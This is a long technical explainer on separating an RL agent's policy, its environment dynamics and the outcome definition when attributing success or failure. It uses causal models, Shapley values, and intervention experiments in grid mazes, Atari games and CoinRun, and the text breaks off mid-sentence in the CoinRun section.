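# Separating policy, environment dynamics and outcome definition when explaining what a reinforcement learning agent achieved

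## Why the same failure can have three different sources

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. The agent receives information about its surroundings, picks an action, and then receives new information and a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to master games and control complex physical systems.

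The environment is everything the agent interacts with, and an episode is one run of the agent in its environment from start to end. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The environment dynamics are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. With discounting, a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

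The people who run an agent often want to know something simpler than its return, such as whether the car crashed or whether the program passed its tests. An outcome definition is a function that turns an episode into an answer to a question like these, or into a number, as the return does.

When an agent fails, its policy may have chosen bad actions, or the environment may have made success unlikely under any policy. The agent may also have done something acceptable, but the rule that labels the episode a failure is too strict or measures the wrong thing. Retraining helps in the first case and may be wasted effort in the other two. Recorded failures often fit all three explanations.

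### A robot with two routes

For example, a robot might carry parcels from a depot to a clinic. It takes a bridge with probability 0.8 and a road otherwise. The bridge trip lasts 8 minutes if the bridge is open and 20 if it is blocked, which happens half the time. The road always takes 12 minutes. The robot cannot see the bridge from the depot. The clinic counts a delivery as a success if the robot arrives within 10 minutes.

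| Episode | Policy probability | Transition probability | Product | Minutes | Verdict, 10-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, open | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 8 | 1 |
| Bridge, blocked | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 20 | 0 |
| Road | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 12 | 0 |

Multiplying each product by its verdict and adding up gives a success rate of 0.40. The general formula has the same shape. It uses the standard ingredients that Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, set out for a reinforcement learning problem: a start distribution d over first states, a policy π and transition probabilities p. Write τ for an episode and Y for the outcome definition. Then

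E[Y] = Σ over τ of { d(s₀) × Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) } × Y(τ)

where Πₜ means the product over all time steps. The braces hold the probability of the episode. The start probability describes the environment, so it goes with the dynamics here; the robot always starts at the depot, which makes it 1. That leaves three things to vary: π, the environment's probabilities, and Y.

An analyst can change the policy, the environment dynamics or the outcome definition while keeping the other two fixed. If the robot always takes the bridge, its success rate becomes 0.50. If it keeps its original policy but the bridge is blocked only 10% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the policy and the bridge stay the same but the time limit is 15 minutes, the road trips also count as successes, and the rate is 0.60.

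The ranking of the sources depends on how large a change one tries, so the 0.72 does not prove that the bridge is the main cause. Cutting the blockages from 50% to 40% gives only 0.48, a smaller gain than always taking the bridge. Whether a change helps or hurts can also depend on the outcome definition. If the robot receives a reward of −1 for every minute, without discounting, its expected return is −13.6. Always taking the bridge lowers that to −14, although it raises the share of deliveries within 10 minutes. The return improves to −12 if the robot always takes the road, even though no delivery then arrives in time.

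The three factors can be separated this cleanly only after training has finished. During training the rewards shape the policy, so changing the outcome rule and then retraining changes the policy too. For example, the robot's best policy is always to take the bridge under the 10-minute limit, but under the 15-minute limit it is always to take the road, which never fails.

### Inside the agent and outside it

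The formula treats the policy as a table of probabilities. To experiment on an agent one needs a somewhat finer picture, and Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a report from the AI company DeepMind, provide one. They describe the loop between agent and environment with four variables at each time step t. Two are external: the world state w and the observation o that reaches the agent. Two are internal: the agent's memory state m and its action a. Four functions link them:

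wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)

oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)

aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

The world's new state depends on its previous state and the agent's last action. The agent sees part of that state, updates its memory and acts. The random seed, ω, is the number from which a computer generates all the chance events of a run. Once ω is fixed, the same episode unfolds every time.

For the robot, w includes its own location and the condition of the bridge, o is what its camera records at the depot, m is the state of its network, and a is the turn it takes. M and A together make up the policy. W and O belong to the environment, so in this scheme a dirty camera is a fault in the environment, even though the camera is bolted to the robot and the resulting wrong turn looks like a bad decision. The outcome definition, which here includes the clinic's time limit, is not in any of the four equations. The clinic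 applies that limit after the episode is over.

A simulator built on such equations lets an analyst rewind an episode, change something, and run it forward again. Changing the seed at the first step produces a new episode, while changing the state at the second step produces a branch that shares its beginning with the original. Déletang and colleagues used these operations in small grid mazes to find out what trained agents rely on. They changed only the surroundings and the behaviour, but note that an analyst could also intervene directly on an agent's internal state.

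### Observing, intervening and imagining

The four equations are an instance of a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the general definition, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model has background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; variables V inside the model; one function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes and from some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over U. The robot needs four functions and two background variables, U₁ and U₂, each an independent random number between 0 and 1:

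Route = bridge if U₁ < 0.8, otherwise road

Bridge = blocked if U₂ < 0.5, otherwise open

Minutes = 12 by road, 8 over an open bridge, 20 over a blocked one

Verdict = 1 if Minutes ≤ 10, otherwise 0

An intervention replaces one of these equations and keeps the rest. Replacing the first line with "Route = bridge", written do(Route = bridge) in Pearl's notation, forces the robot over the bridge whatever the value of U₁. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) explains this in terms of probabilities. The full distribution is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes, and an intervention removes only the factor for the variable being set. The single changes to the robot also replace one line each. A new first line changes the policy, a new second line changes the dynamics, and a new last line changes the outcome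 definition.

Even a very long log of a robot's trips may not show how often the robot would succeed if it always took the bridge. Suppose the log shows 40% fast bridge trips, 40% slow bridge trips and 20% road trips. The robot described above produces this log. So does a second robot that hears a traffic report nobody logs, in a town where the bridge is open only 40% of the time. This robot takes the bridge whenever it is open. When the bridge is blocked, it takes the road one time in three and otherwise crosses anyway. Logging more trips of the same kind would not distinguish the two robots, because the log doesn't record the bridge's condition on road trips. Yet if each robot were forced to take the bridge every time, the success rate would be 0.50 for the first and 0.40 for the second. A third robot that takes the road only when the bridge is open would also fit the log, and its success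 rate would be 0.60.

The trouble comes from a confounder, a hidden common cause of the action and the result. Bareinboim and colleagues show how badly a confounder can mislead, using an invented clinic where patients' age, on a scale from 0 to 1, affects both treatment and recovery. Physicians give treatment 1 to patients below 0.8 and treatment 0 to older ones. Under treatment 0, a patient recovers if their age is below 0.4; under treatment 1, the threshold is lower by Δ. If Δ is 0.2, the clinic's records show recovery in 25% of the patients on treatment 1 and none of those on treatment 0. If the physicians assigned treatments without regard to age, 20% would recover on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0. Treatment 1 looks better in the records because the physicians never gave treatment 0 to anyone young enough to benefit from it.

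In the second example, a store manager decides each day whether to restock, and the manager's operating errors affect both the order and the profit. The manager's rule earns an expected 0.1 a day. An intervention that replaces only this rule with one that depends on the current stock, and not on the errors, raises that to 0.82. With a discount factor of 0.9, the long-run totals are 1 and 8.2. Every other equation stayed the same, so the whole difference comes from the change of policy.

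Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own exploration avoids this problem because it has access to the causes of its own actions. No hidden common cause can then link those actions to the rewards, so ordinary conditional probabilities are also causal ones. Records can mislead when someone learns from another agent's records without seeing everything that agent saw. In their sports example, an injury affects both a player's decision to shoot and the chance of scoring, and the player knows about the injury but the coach does not. Like the coach, an analyst who reads a deployed agent's logs usually hasn't seen everything the agent saw.

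An analyst who forces an action still learns only what happens on average. A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular episode if one thing had been different and the chance events unaffected by that change had stayed the same. To compute it, an analyst uses the record of the episode to infer the background variables, replaces the equation for the thing being changed, and recalculates. Schulte and Poupart distinguish two kinds of counterfactual. "What if I had taken a shot instead of making a pass?" is a what-if question. "I failed to score. What if I had taken a shot?" is a hindsight question, because it also uses the observed result. They show that answering hindsight questions requires a causal model even when an agent learns from its own experience. In the robot example, the chance that a bridge trip will succeed is 0.50 beforehand. After a trip of 20 minutes,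 the chance that a second robot, sent over the bridge in the first one's place, would have succeeded is 0.

Hindsight also separates failures that carry the same label. In the table, each row changes one thing in a failed episode.

| Change | Failure over the bridge, 20 minutes | Failure by road, 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The robot takes the other route | 12 minutes, still a failure | 8 or 20 minutes, success with probability 0.5 |
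| The bridge is open | 8 minutes, success | No effect, still a failure |
| The limit is 15 minutes | Still a failure | Success |

Two thirds of the robot's failures are bridge failures. If only one thing could be changed, only a different environment would have turned these into successes. The longer limit would have been enough for the remaining third, and an open bridge would not have helped.

### Changing two things at once

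For the failure over the bridge, neither the other route nor the longer limit helps alone. Together they do, because 12 minutes is within 15. The averages show the same dependence, and more sharply:

| Policy | 10-minute limit | 15-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge with probability 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Always road | 0 | 1.00 |

Switching to the road changes the result by −0.40 under the strict limit and +0.40 under the lenient one, so its effect can't be stated without naming the limit.

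The effects of separate changes also don't add up to their combined effect. On its own, having the robot always take the bridge adds 0.10 to the success rate, cutting the blockages to 10% adds 0.32, and raising the limit to 15 minutes adds 0.20. These gains sum to 0.62, but making all three changes together raises the success rate from 0.40 to 0.90, a gain of only 0.50. The combined gain is smaller because the longer limit helps only road trips, and the robot makes no road trips if it always takes the bridge.

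*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a method for language-model agents in which the user supplies the outcome function. The paper describes the same problem for a failure that requires two bad steps. If each step is tested while the other is held bad, each appears fully responsible, so the two effects sum to about 2. If the other step varies freely instead, both effects are near 0.

Statisticians have met the same problem in systems without agents. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) studied how to identify which parts of a system, such as a supply chain, caused a change in its results. They treat the system as made up of mechanisms that can each be replaced without changing the others, and they replace the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time. How much each replacement changes the result depends on which replacements came before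 it, so the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary".

Their remedy is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of cooperation. Let v(T) be the result when the factors in the set T have their new form and the others their old one. The Shapley value of factor j is its contribution v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T), averaged over all orders in which one could change the n factors:

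φⱼ = Σ over T without j of [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in T come before j. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament of 100 members in which parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2. Any two parties can pass a bill together, but none can alone. Each party therefore has a Shapley value of one third, and C has as much voting power as A or B despite having only two seats.

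This is the only way of sharing the change that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total change. Two factors that contribute equally in every combination receive equal shares. A factor that never contributes receives nothing. If we add two results, each factor's share of the sum is the sum of its separate shares.

The Shapley values for the three changes just described are 0.04 for the policy, 0.36 for the bridge and 0.10 for the limit, which sum to the actual gain of 0.50. That seems a reasonable summary. In the other case, the clinic raises the limit to 15 minutes and retrains the robot, which learns to always take the road. The success rate rises from 0.40 to 1.00.

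| Order | Effect of the policy | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy first | 0 − 0.40 = −0.40 | 1.00 − 0 = +1.00 |
| Limit first | 1.00 − 0.60 = +0.40 | 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | +0.60 |

The arithmetic is right, and the zero is easy to misread. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), which applies Shapley values to drops in a model's performance, includes a proof that an unchanged mechanism receives zero, but a mechanism that changed can also receive zero. The robot's policy did change, and the change matters in either order, but its two effects cancel. An engineer who concluded from the zero that retraining was unnecessary would keep the old policy and end up with 0.60 instead of 1.00.

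Instead of averaging over all orders, one could fix a single order. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes a method that changes causes before their effects. The robot's route comes before the verdict, so the policy would be changed first and receive −0.40, and the limit would receive +1.00. With a fixed order, the number of combinations to estimate grows linearly with the number of mechanisms, whereas for Shapley values it grows exponentially. But a fixed order does not capture how the effect of one change depends on the others. For this reason, recent work on root causes, such as *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026), still averages over all orders.

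Averaging can also obscure why the outcome changed between two single episodes. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) applies the Shapley value to one unit at a time, splitting a change in its output between the mechanism and the input. Suppose the robot failed on Monday, taking 12 minutes under a 10-minute limit, and succeeded on Tuesday, taking 8 minutes under a 15-minute limit. Either the faster trip or the longer limit would have been enough for success. Whichever change is made first therefore gets all the credit, and the Shapley value, which averages over both orders, gives each one half. The split would be the same if success had required both changes.

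### Compared with what?

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) raises this kind of objection. It concerns a different use of the Shapley value, dividing a model's prediction among its inputs, but much of the argument also applies here. In one example, a model multiplies together independent inputs that each average zero. Every input then receives the same share of the prediction, whatever its value. The paper also shows that listing an exact duplicate of an input as a separate item changes the other inputs' shares, although the model's predictions stay the same.

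The shares in the robot example also depend on how finely the analyst divides the factors. Suppose that raising the limit takes two steps, amending a contract and editing a scoring program, and that neither has any effect without the other. If the analyst counts them as two factors, each receives about 0.37 and the policy's share drops from 0 to about −0.13, even though the robot, the bridge and the deliveries are unchanged.

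An explanation must also specify which result is being divided. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour from its outcomes, using the example of a vehicle at a junction where both turnings lead to the destination by equally long routes. A road sign there affects which way the vehicle turns but not how far it travels. Their earlier conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), makes the related point that Shapley values applied to a policy explain the agent's decisions but not its performance. Similarly, if the clinic allowed 20 minutes, the robot's choice of route would still be worth explaining, but it would not affect success.

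Kumar and colleagues draw on research finding that when people explain things to one another, they answer questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?". A Shapley value averages the answers to many such questions, and the average need not equal the effect of any change that somebody could actually make. For example, the robot's policy gets a value of zero, even though switching the route changes the success rate from any of the four combinations of policy and limit. People who divide a return into skill and luck must also choose a Q, since they need an expected result to compare an episode with before they can call it lucky.

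The Shapley value is still useful, because it guarantees that the shares add up, and where effects are roughly additive it gives about the same answer as changing one factor at a time. But the analyst still has to specify the comparison. An attribution to the policy, the dynamics or the outcome definition has a definite meaning only when the analyst states what replaced what, which values the other two factors had at the time, and which result was measured. "Switching from the original policy to the road lowers on-time deliveries by 40 percentage points under the 10-minute limit" meets that standard, but "The policy caused the failures" leaves the comparison unstated, so for this robot the same four numbers could be used to defend or refute it.

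## Grid mazes: changing the surroundings to learn what an agent relies on

The robot's policy was known in advance, but an analyst has to find out by experiment what a trained neural network responds to. Déletang and colleagues posted a set of such experiments in March 2021, all in mazes only a few squares across. The experiments cover six use cases, each built around a question someone might ask about an agent.

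The analyst treats the agent as a black box and changes only the maze, the agent's position or its actions. Google DeepMind later released code for this, the *agent debugger*, which can rewind an episode. At each step, the program saves the agent's state, the environment's state and a list of actions that the analyst wants to force next. It also saves the random seed, but not the network's weights, because the same trained network keeps running after every change.

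For each question, Déletang and colleagues ran about 1,000 episodes and fitted a small causal model to them. The analyst draws a diagram of which variables affect which, then uses the episodes to estimate the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The fitted model gives both ordinary conditional probabilities, P(Y | X = x), and probabilities under an intervention, P(Y | do(X = x)).

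### The pill or the floor

The grass-sand maze is T-shaped. A reward pill lies at the end of the left or right arm, and the floor is either grass or sand. In the original mazes, each floor type always appears with the same pill position. Agent A had trained only on these mazes, while Agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor type and pill position.

| Probability of going left | Agent A | Agent B |
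|---|---|---|
| Pill observed on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill set on the left by intervention | 0.536 | 0.996 |

The two rows use the same behaviour with different weights. Write T for the arm the agent chooses, R for the side with the pill and F for the floor. Then

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ over f of P(T = left | R = left, F = f) × P(F = f | R = left)

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ over f of P(T = left | R = left, F = f) × P(F = f)

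In the original mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so the first sum gives weight only to that floor, while the second gives weight to both. An agent that looks only at the floor would score 1 on one floor and 0 on the other. Because the two floors are about equally common, its second sum would be about one half, which is close to Agent A's 0.536.

The original mazes never combine a pill on the left with the "wrong" floor, so no amount of watching agent A in them would show what it does in that case. The program that generates the mazes sets both the floor and the pill's position, which makes it a confounder, like patients' age in the clinic example. To break the link, the analyst has to move the pill without changing the floor.

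Agent A's policy is the source of its failures in the altered mazes. Success still means reaching the pill, and agent B's score of 0.996 shows that the altered mazes are still easy to solve. Without a comparison like agent B, one could object that the change had simply made the task harder. Agent A's success in the original mazes, however, depends on the maze generator as much as on the policy, and nothing in A's training favored the pill over the floor.

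Moving the pill shows that agent A does not follow it, but not what A follows instead. Déletang and colleagues had to suspect that A was responding to the floor and test that separately, and they found that A's choices varied with the floor.

### A cue stored in the agent's position

In the floor-memory maze, the type of floor at the start indicates which way the agent should turn at the end of a corridor. The agent sees only the squares around it, so the cue is out of view by the time it has to turn. According to a comment in the released code, the agent must remember the colour. But an agent with no internal memory also learned to solve the maze.

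The agent walked along one wall after one cue and along the opposite wall after the other, so its position at the end of the corridor indicated which way to turn. This requires a corridor wide enough for the agent to choose a side, and the code includes a version three squares wide.

Both agents walk down a corridor and turn the right way, so their behavior looks the same. To tell them apart, the analyst pushes each agent to the opposite wall as it walks.

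| Probability of the correct turn after the push | One cue | Other cue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with internal memory | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Agent without internal memory | 0.107 | 0.004 |

An agent that was confused by the push and guessed would be right about half the time. The memoryless agent does far worse than that, so it must still have been relying on its position, which now led it to the wrong choice.

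The experiment shows that one agent's memory state held information about the cue, even though nobody looked inside either network. In DeepMind's four equations, the action depends only on the memory state m and the random seed, and m depends on its previous value and the current observation. After the push, the agent sees what it would have seen if the other cue had appeared and it had walked along the other wall. If m held nothing about the cue, the agent would now turn the way the other cue requires. The agent with memory turns the way the original cue requires, so the information must have been in m.

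Failure after the push is weaker evidence about the agent's memory than success is. An agent that fails has relied on its position, but it might still have a working memory that it does not use for this purpose. Success does not show where in the network the cue is stored or in what form, but experiments that edit activations directly can address that question.

The agent with memory passes the test that the memoryless agent fails, so one would fix the failure by replacing the memoryless agent's policy. But that agent's earlier successes also depended a good deal on the environment dynamics, because the maze reliably left it wherever it had walked. The same policy would often fail on a robot in a building where people jostle it.

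Researchers had considered using the environment as memory long before the floor-memory maze. *Learning Policies with External Memory* gives the agent memory bits outside itself and extra actions that change them. With enough bits, the best policy without internal memory makes the whole system behave optimally. The agent in the floor-memory maze received no such bits and found a substitute.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, have since given the idea a formal definition. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier. Their example is a folded page corner, which shows that the page was once unfolded. They prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be dropped without losing information about what comes next. An agent "externalizes memory" if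 it would need more internal capacity to do equally well in a copy of the environment that has the same actions and rewards but no artifacts.

To test this, they trained simple learning agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with or without a visible path. A linear agent with 16 adjustable weights per action did better with the shortest path visible than one with 64 weights and no path. In another experiment, the agent's own movements left a slowly fading trail, with no reward for leaving or following it. The agents again needed less capacity, although the effect was statistically significant at only one of the sizes tested.

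These results make it less likely that the wall-following agent was peculiar to one maze. But Martin and colleagues trained separate agents in each setting, so they measured how much the surroundings help an agent learn, whereas the push measures what a trained agent relies on.

### An average that hides a failure

In the pick-up task, the agent only has to collect a pill. Agent B succeeds with probability 0.965 on the test distribution, but when the analyst moves the pill to the north side, that probability drops to 0.230. Agent A can collect the pill there, so the pill is still reachable, and B's low success rate is again due to its policy.

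A little arithmetic shows how the weakness stayed hidden. Suppose that a share q of the ordinary test mazes have the pill in the north, and that agent B does as badly there as in the altered mazes. Even if B never failed anywhere else, its average would be

0.230 × q + 1 × (1 − q)

For this to reach 0.965, q can be at most about 0.045, so fewer than one test maze in twenty can have been of the kind that agent B fails. With so few of these mazes, or none, someone going through the recorded failures would have little evidence of a pattern.

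The headline success rate describes a policy together with a particular collection of mazes. Starting positions are part of the environment, so changing them can lower an agent's success rate from 0.965 to 0.230 without any change to its policy or to the definition of success. A stricter outcome definition, such as the success rate in the worst region of the maze, would have given agent B a lower score, but only if someone had tested it in the northern mazes.

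### Why does the agent fetch the key?

In the key-door maze, a pill lies behind a door that may be open or closed at the start, and a key opens the door. Both agents nearly always get the pill, so there is no failure to explain. The question is whether an agent fetches the key because the door is closed or would fetch it either way.

| Quantity | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the key when the door is closed | 0.998 | 0.998 |
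| Fetches the key when the door is open | 0.513 | 0.996 |
| Effect of the door on success, through the key | 0.2338 | 0.0014 |

The last row is a path-specific effect: the part of a cause's influence that travels along one chain of variables, here from the door to the key to the pill. Let D be the state of the door, K = 1 if the agent takes the key, and R = 1 if it gets the pill. Déletang and colleagues compute the chance of success when the door influences only the decision about the key:

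f(d) = Σ over k of P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) × P(K = k | do(D = d))

Since K has only two values, the difference f(closed) − f(open) reduces to a product with one factor for each link in the chain:

[P(R = 1 | do(K = 1)) − P(R = 1 | do(K = 0))] × [P(K = 1 | do(D = closed)) − P(K = 1 | do(D = open))]

For agent A this is (0.979 − 0.497) × (0.998 − 0.513), or 0.482 × 0.485. For agent B the second factor is close to zero, because the state of the door barely affects whether it fetches the key. Agent B was trained only with closed doors.

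Raw observation of agent A is misleading because it makes the key look useless, or even slightly harmful. The agent gets the pill with probability 0.974 in episodes where it has the key and 0.989 in episodes where it doesn't. The policy confounds this comparison, because agent A goes without the key almost only when the door is open and no key is needed. Recording the state of the door would not entirely solve the problem, since agent A hardly ever faces a closed door without the key, leaving almost no episodes from which to learn what happens then. When the analyst controls whether the agent has the key, it succeeds without the key with probability only 0.497.

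The overall effect of closing the door would also be misleading. Closing it lowers agent A's success rate only slightly, from 0.995 to 0.960, but this small loss combines a large harm (the closed door is in the way) with a large benefit (the agent responds by getting the key). We learn about the agent's policy only from the benefit.

The figure of 0.2338 is an average over closed and open doors. If an agent can never pass a closed door without the key, then having the key determines whether it succeeds when the door is closed and has no effect when the door is open. Raising agent A's rate of fetching the key from its open-door level to its closed-door level would then add about 0.47 to its success rate with closed doors and nothing with open ones. The effect of one factor depends on the other, as it did with the robot's policy and the clinic's time limit, which made those hard to separate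 too.

### Two diagrams, one set of data

All of these calculations start from a diagram that the analyst has drawn, and the data may not be able to tell a right diagram from a wrong one. The mimic experiment shows this in its simplest form. Two agents, red and blue, move together, and one of them is copying the other. Suppose the leader picks left or right by tossing a coin and the follower always copies. Whichever agent leads, the recording shows both going left half the time and both going right half the time. In symbols,

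P(red) × P(blue | red) = P(blue) × P(red | blue)

and the two sides correspond to opposite causal stories. If the analyst forces blue to go left, the stories come apart. Red goes left every time if red is the follower, and only half the time if red is the leader.

The intervention gives a clear answer because the analyst was considering only two possibilities and knew which action to force. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the analyst guessing the right hypothesis, and this seems to be its most serious limit. The grass-sand maze has only a few cues the agent could plausibly be using. If agent A had relied on a slight difference in one wall's brightness, an analyst who tested only the pill and the floor would have found that it follows neither and would have had to keep guessing.

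They also acknowledge that they do not quantify uncertainty, but some of it can be reconstructed. They started from a flat prior, which treats all probabilities as equally likely before any data are seen. An event that happens k times in n episodes then gets the estimate (k + 1)/(n + 2). The recurring 0.996 equals 251/252, which is what 250 successes in 250 episodes would give. Likewise, 0.004 equals 1/252, or no successes in 250, and 0.107 equals 27/252, or 26 successes. If each estimate does come from 250 episodes, the true rate behind 0.996 is above 0.988 with 95% probability, and the one behind 0.107 is probably between 0.07 and 0.15. Margins of this size could not reverse any of the comparisons.

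The path effects are reported to four decimal places, but they are less precise than that. If about 500 episodes began with an open door, the 0.513 alone is uncertain by about 0.04 in either direction, and agent B's 0.0014 could well be zero. These margins also leave out the variation between training runs. A second network trained in the same way might behave differently, and running more episodes with the first network would not show that difference.

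### From mazes to Atari games

The remaining limit is that the mazes are small. Before DeepMind's study, researchers had already made single changes in a larger world. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a simulator of the Atari game Amidar in which an experimenter can add or remove a character, or adjust one of its properties, without changing anything else. Changing one component at a time avoids confounding and shows where an agent fails.

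In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. Because the games' source code is proprietary, they made the changes by overwriting values in the emulated console's memory while the game was running. Their clearest example is Pong. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height nearly reveals the ball's, just as the floor revealed the pill. In one variation, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is heading towards the agent. The ball is just as visible and no harder to hit, but agents trained on the original game play worse because they had been using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

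Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, would not have revealed this. In Pong, they mark the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the agent is tracking the ball. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested claims based on such maps by changing the games, and concluded that the maps are better suited to suggesting hypotheses than to confirming them.

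A drop in score after a change to the game could still mean that the game became harder. A second agent ruled this out in the mazes, and Blüml and colleagues checked for it by testing people. On 15 games, volunteers practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. Their scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, in most cases by a lot. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep learning agents tested, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels did better, especially with changes of colour, but their performance also dropped on most changes to the gameplay.

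The comparison supports blaming the policies, with some reservations. The volunteers always played the variation last, so part of their improvement may be due to practice. They could also keep learning during those 15 minutes, whereas the networks' weights were frozen. Some variations change the scoring opportunities as well as the dynamics. In Kangaroo, for example, the player can earn points by punching monkeys, and one variation removes the monkeys. An agent that had learned to rely on those points would score less even if it moved as skilfully as before. In Bank Heist, the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also raises the reward for a robbery, so a change in score reflects both the new dynamics and the new reward.

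Human results can also weaken an earlier interpretation. *HackAtari* (2024), the paper that introduced the variations, reported that agents did worse at Ms. Pac-Man when the walls were rearranged, and took this to show that they follow a remembered pattern instead of navigating. Blüml and colleagues later gave people a new maze layout, and the players' scores also fell, though by much less. Fatigue may be the reason, or the people may have memorised a safe route too. Either way, a defect peculiar to the agents can't explain the whole drop in their scores.

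The Atari work handles uncertainty better than the maze work, with 95% confidence intervals, several independently trained copies of most agents, and 30 episodes for each game. It helps less with forming hypotheses. Someone still had to think of freezing the opponent in Pong, and a general fall in performance across many variations shows that agents depend on something but not what it is.

### Automating the guess

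Google DeepMind (2022) made the experiments more systematic in a follow-up that described algorithms for deciding whether a system contains an agent. It defined an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour when its actions begin to affect the world differently. More recent work uses language models to search for hypotheses.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to the board game Diplomacy. A program generated hypotheses about how language-model agents behave during training, and the researchers put ten of these into the prompt of a model that had not been trained on the game. It averaged 43.65 points with the hypotheses and 38.20 without them. The paper describes ten games in each condition and reports a t-statistic of 2.91 (p = 0.006). If the spreads it gives are standard deviations, ten games per condition would give a t-statistic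 of only about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance, while 2.91 would fit twenty games per condition. A larger problem for attribution is that the test used an untrained model, so it can show that the listed behaviours are useful in Diplomacy, but not that the trained agents did well because of them.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a closer counterpart to the maze experiments built for language models, with the prompt in place of the maze. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model looks through them for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, measuring how often the behaviour still occurs after each edit. Another model judges how well the experiments support the explanation. In one case, a model made a coding error because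 a function's parameter names were misleading.

CHIVE has produced thousands of explanations this way, without a person having to guess each one. It can still miss the true cause if the investigating agent never thinks to edit it. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong, and treat only the measured results of the edits as established. The behaviours are also fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. *CausaLab* (2026) tests how well language models choose informative experiments. In its simulated laboratory, an agent sets one property of a crystal at a time and has to work out the hidden equations that determine the crystal's frequency.

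*Would this change your answer?* specifies that CHIVE's explanations are claims about the model's behaviour, not accounts of its internal computation. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether reading a model's activations helps an AI agent predict if a given edit would change the model's behaviour. An agent with tools for reading activations predicted no better than one that had only the transcript. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other.

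## CoinRun and Sokoban: changing an agent's internal variables

Pushing an agent across the corridor showed that its memory held the cue, but it did not show where in the network the cue was stored or in what form. To find that out, an analyst has to change something inside the network while keeping the level the same. In DeepMind's four equations, this means intervening on the memory state m, or on the functions M and A, without changing W and O.

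Training sets a network's weights, and the network computes its activations anew for each input. An activation edit overrides some activations only at the steps the analyst chooses, whereas a weight edit changes the policy itself and affects every step.

Before editing, the analyst needs to know which activations stand for what. Suppose a layer produces a vector g of 32 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a concept from such vectors, for example whether a box will move left. For each possible answer k it learns a vector wₖ and computes the score wₖ · g, and the answer with the highest score is its prediction. An accurate probe shows that g contains the information, but the network might never use it. To test this, the analyst adds the probe's own vector to the activations:

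g′ = g + α wₖ

Here α is the strength of the edit. The score for answer k rises by α‖wₖ‖², so a large enough α makes the probe give that answer. The analyst then runs the agent in the unaltered level and sees whether it acts as if that answer were true. The analyst also needs a control edit of the same size in a random direction, because almost any disturbance might change what a network does.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

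CoinRun is a platform game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin at the end of the level, avoiding enemies, lava and stationary buzzsaws. A program generates a new level each time, so agents cannot rely on memorising them. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the game for about 2 billion time steps. The network receives one 64 × 64 image at a time and has no memory. It outputs action probabilities and a value, which estimates the return. Since only the coin brings a reward, the value is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

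To find features, they divided this value among the activations of the third of the network's five convolutional layers. They raised all the activations together from zero to their actual levels a and added up how much each one contributed to the value V along the way:

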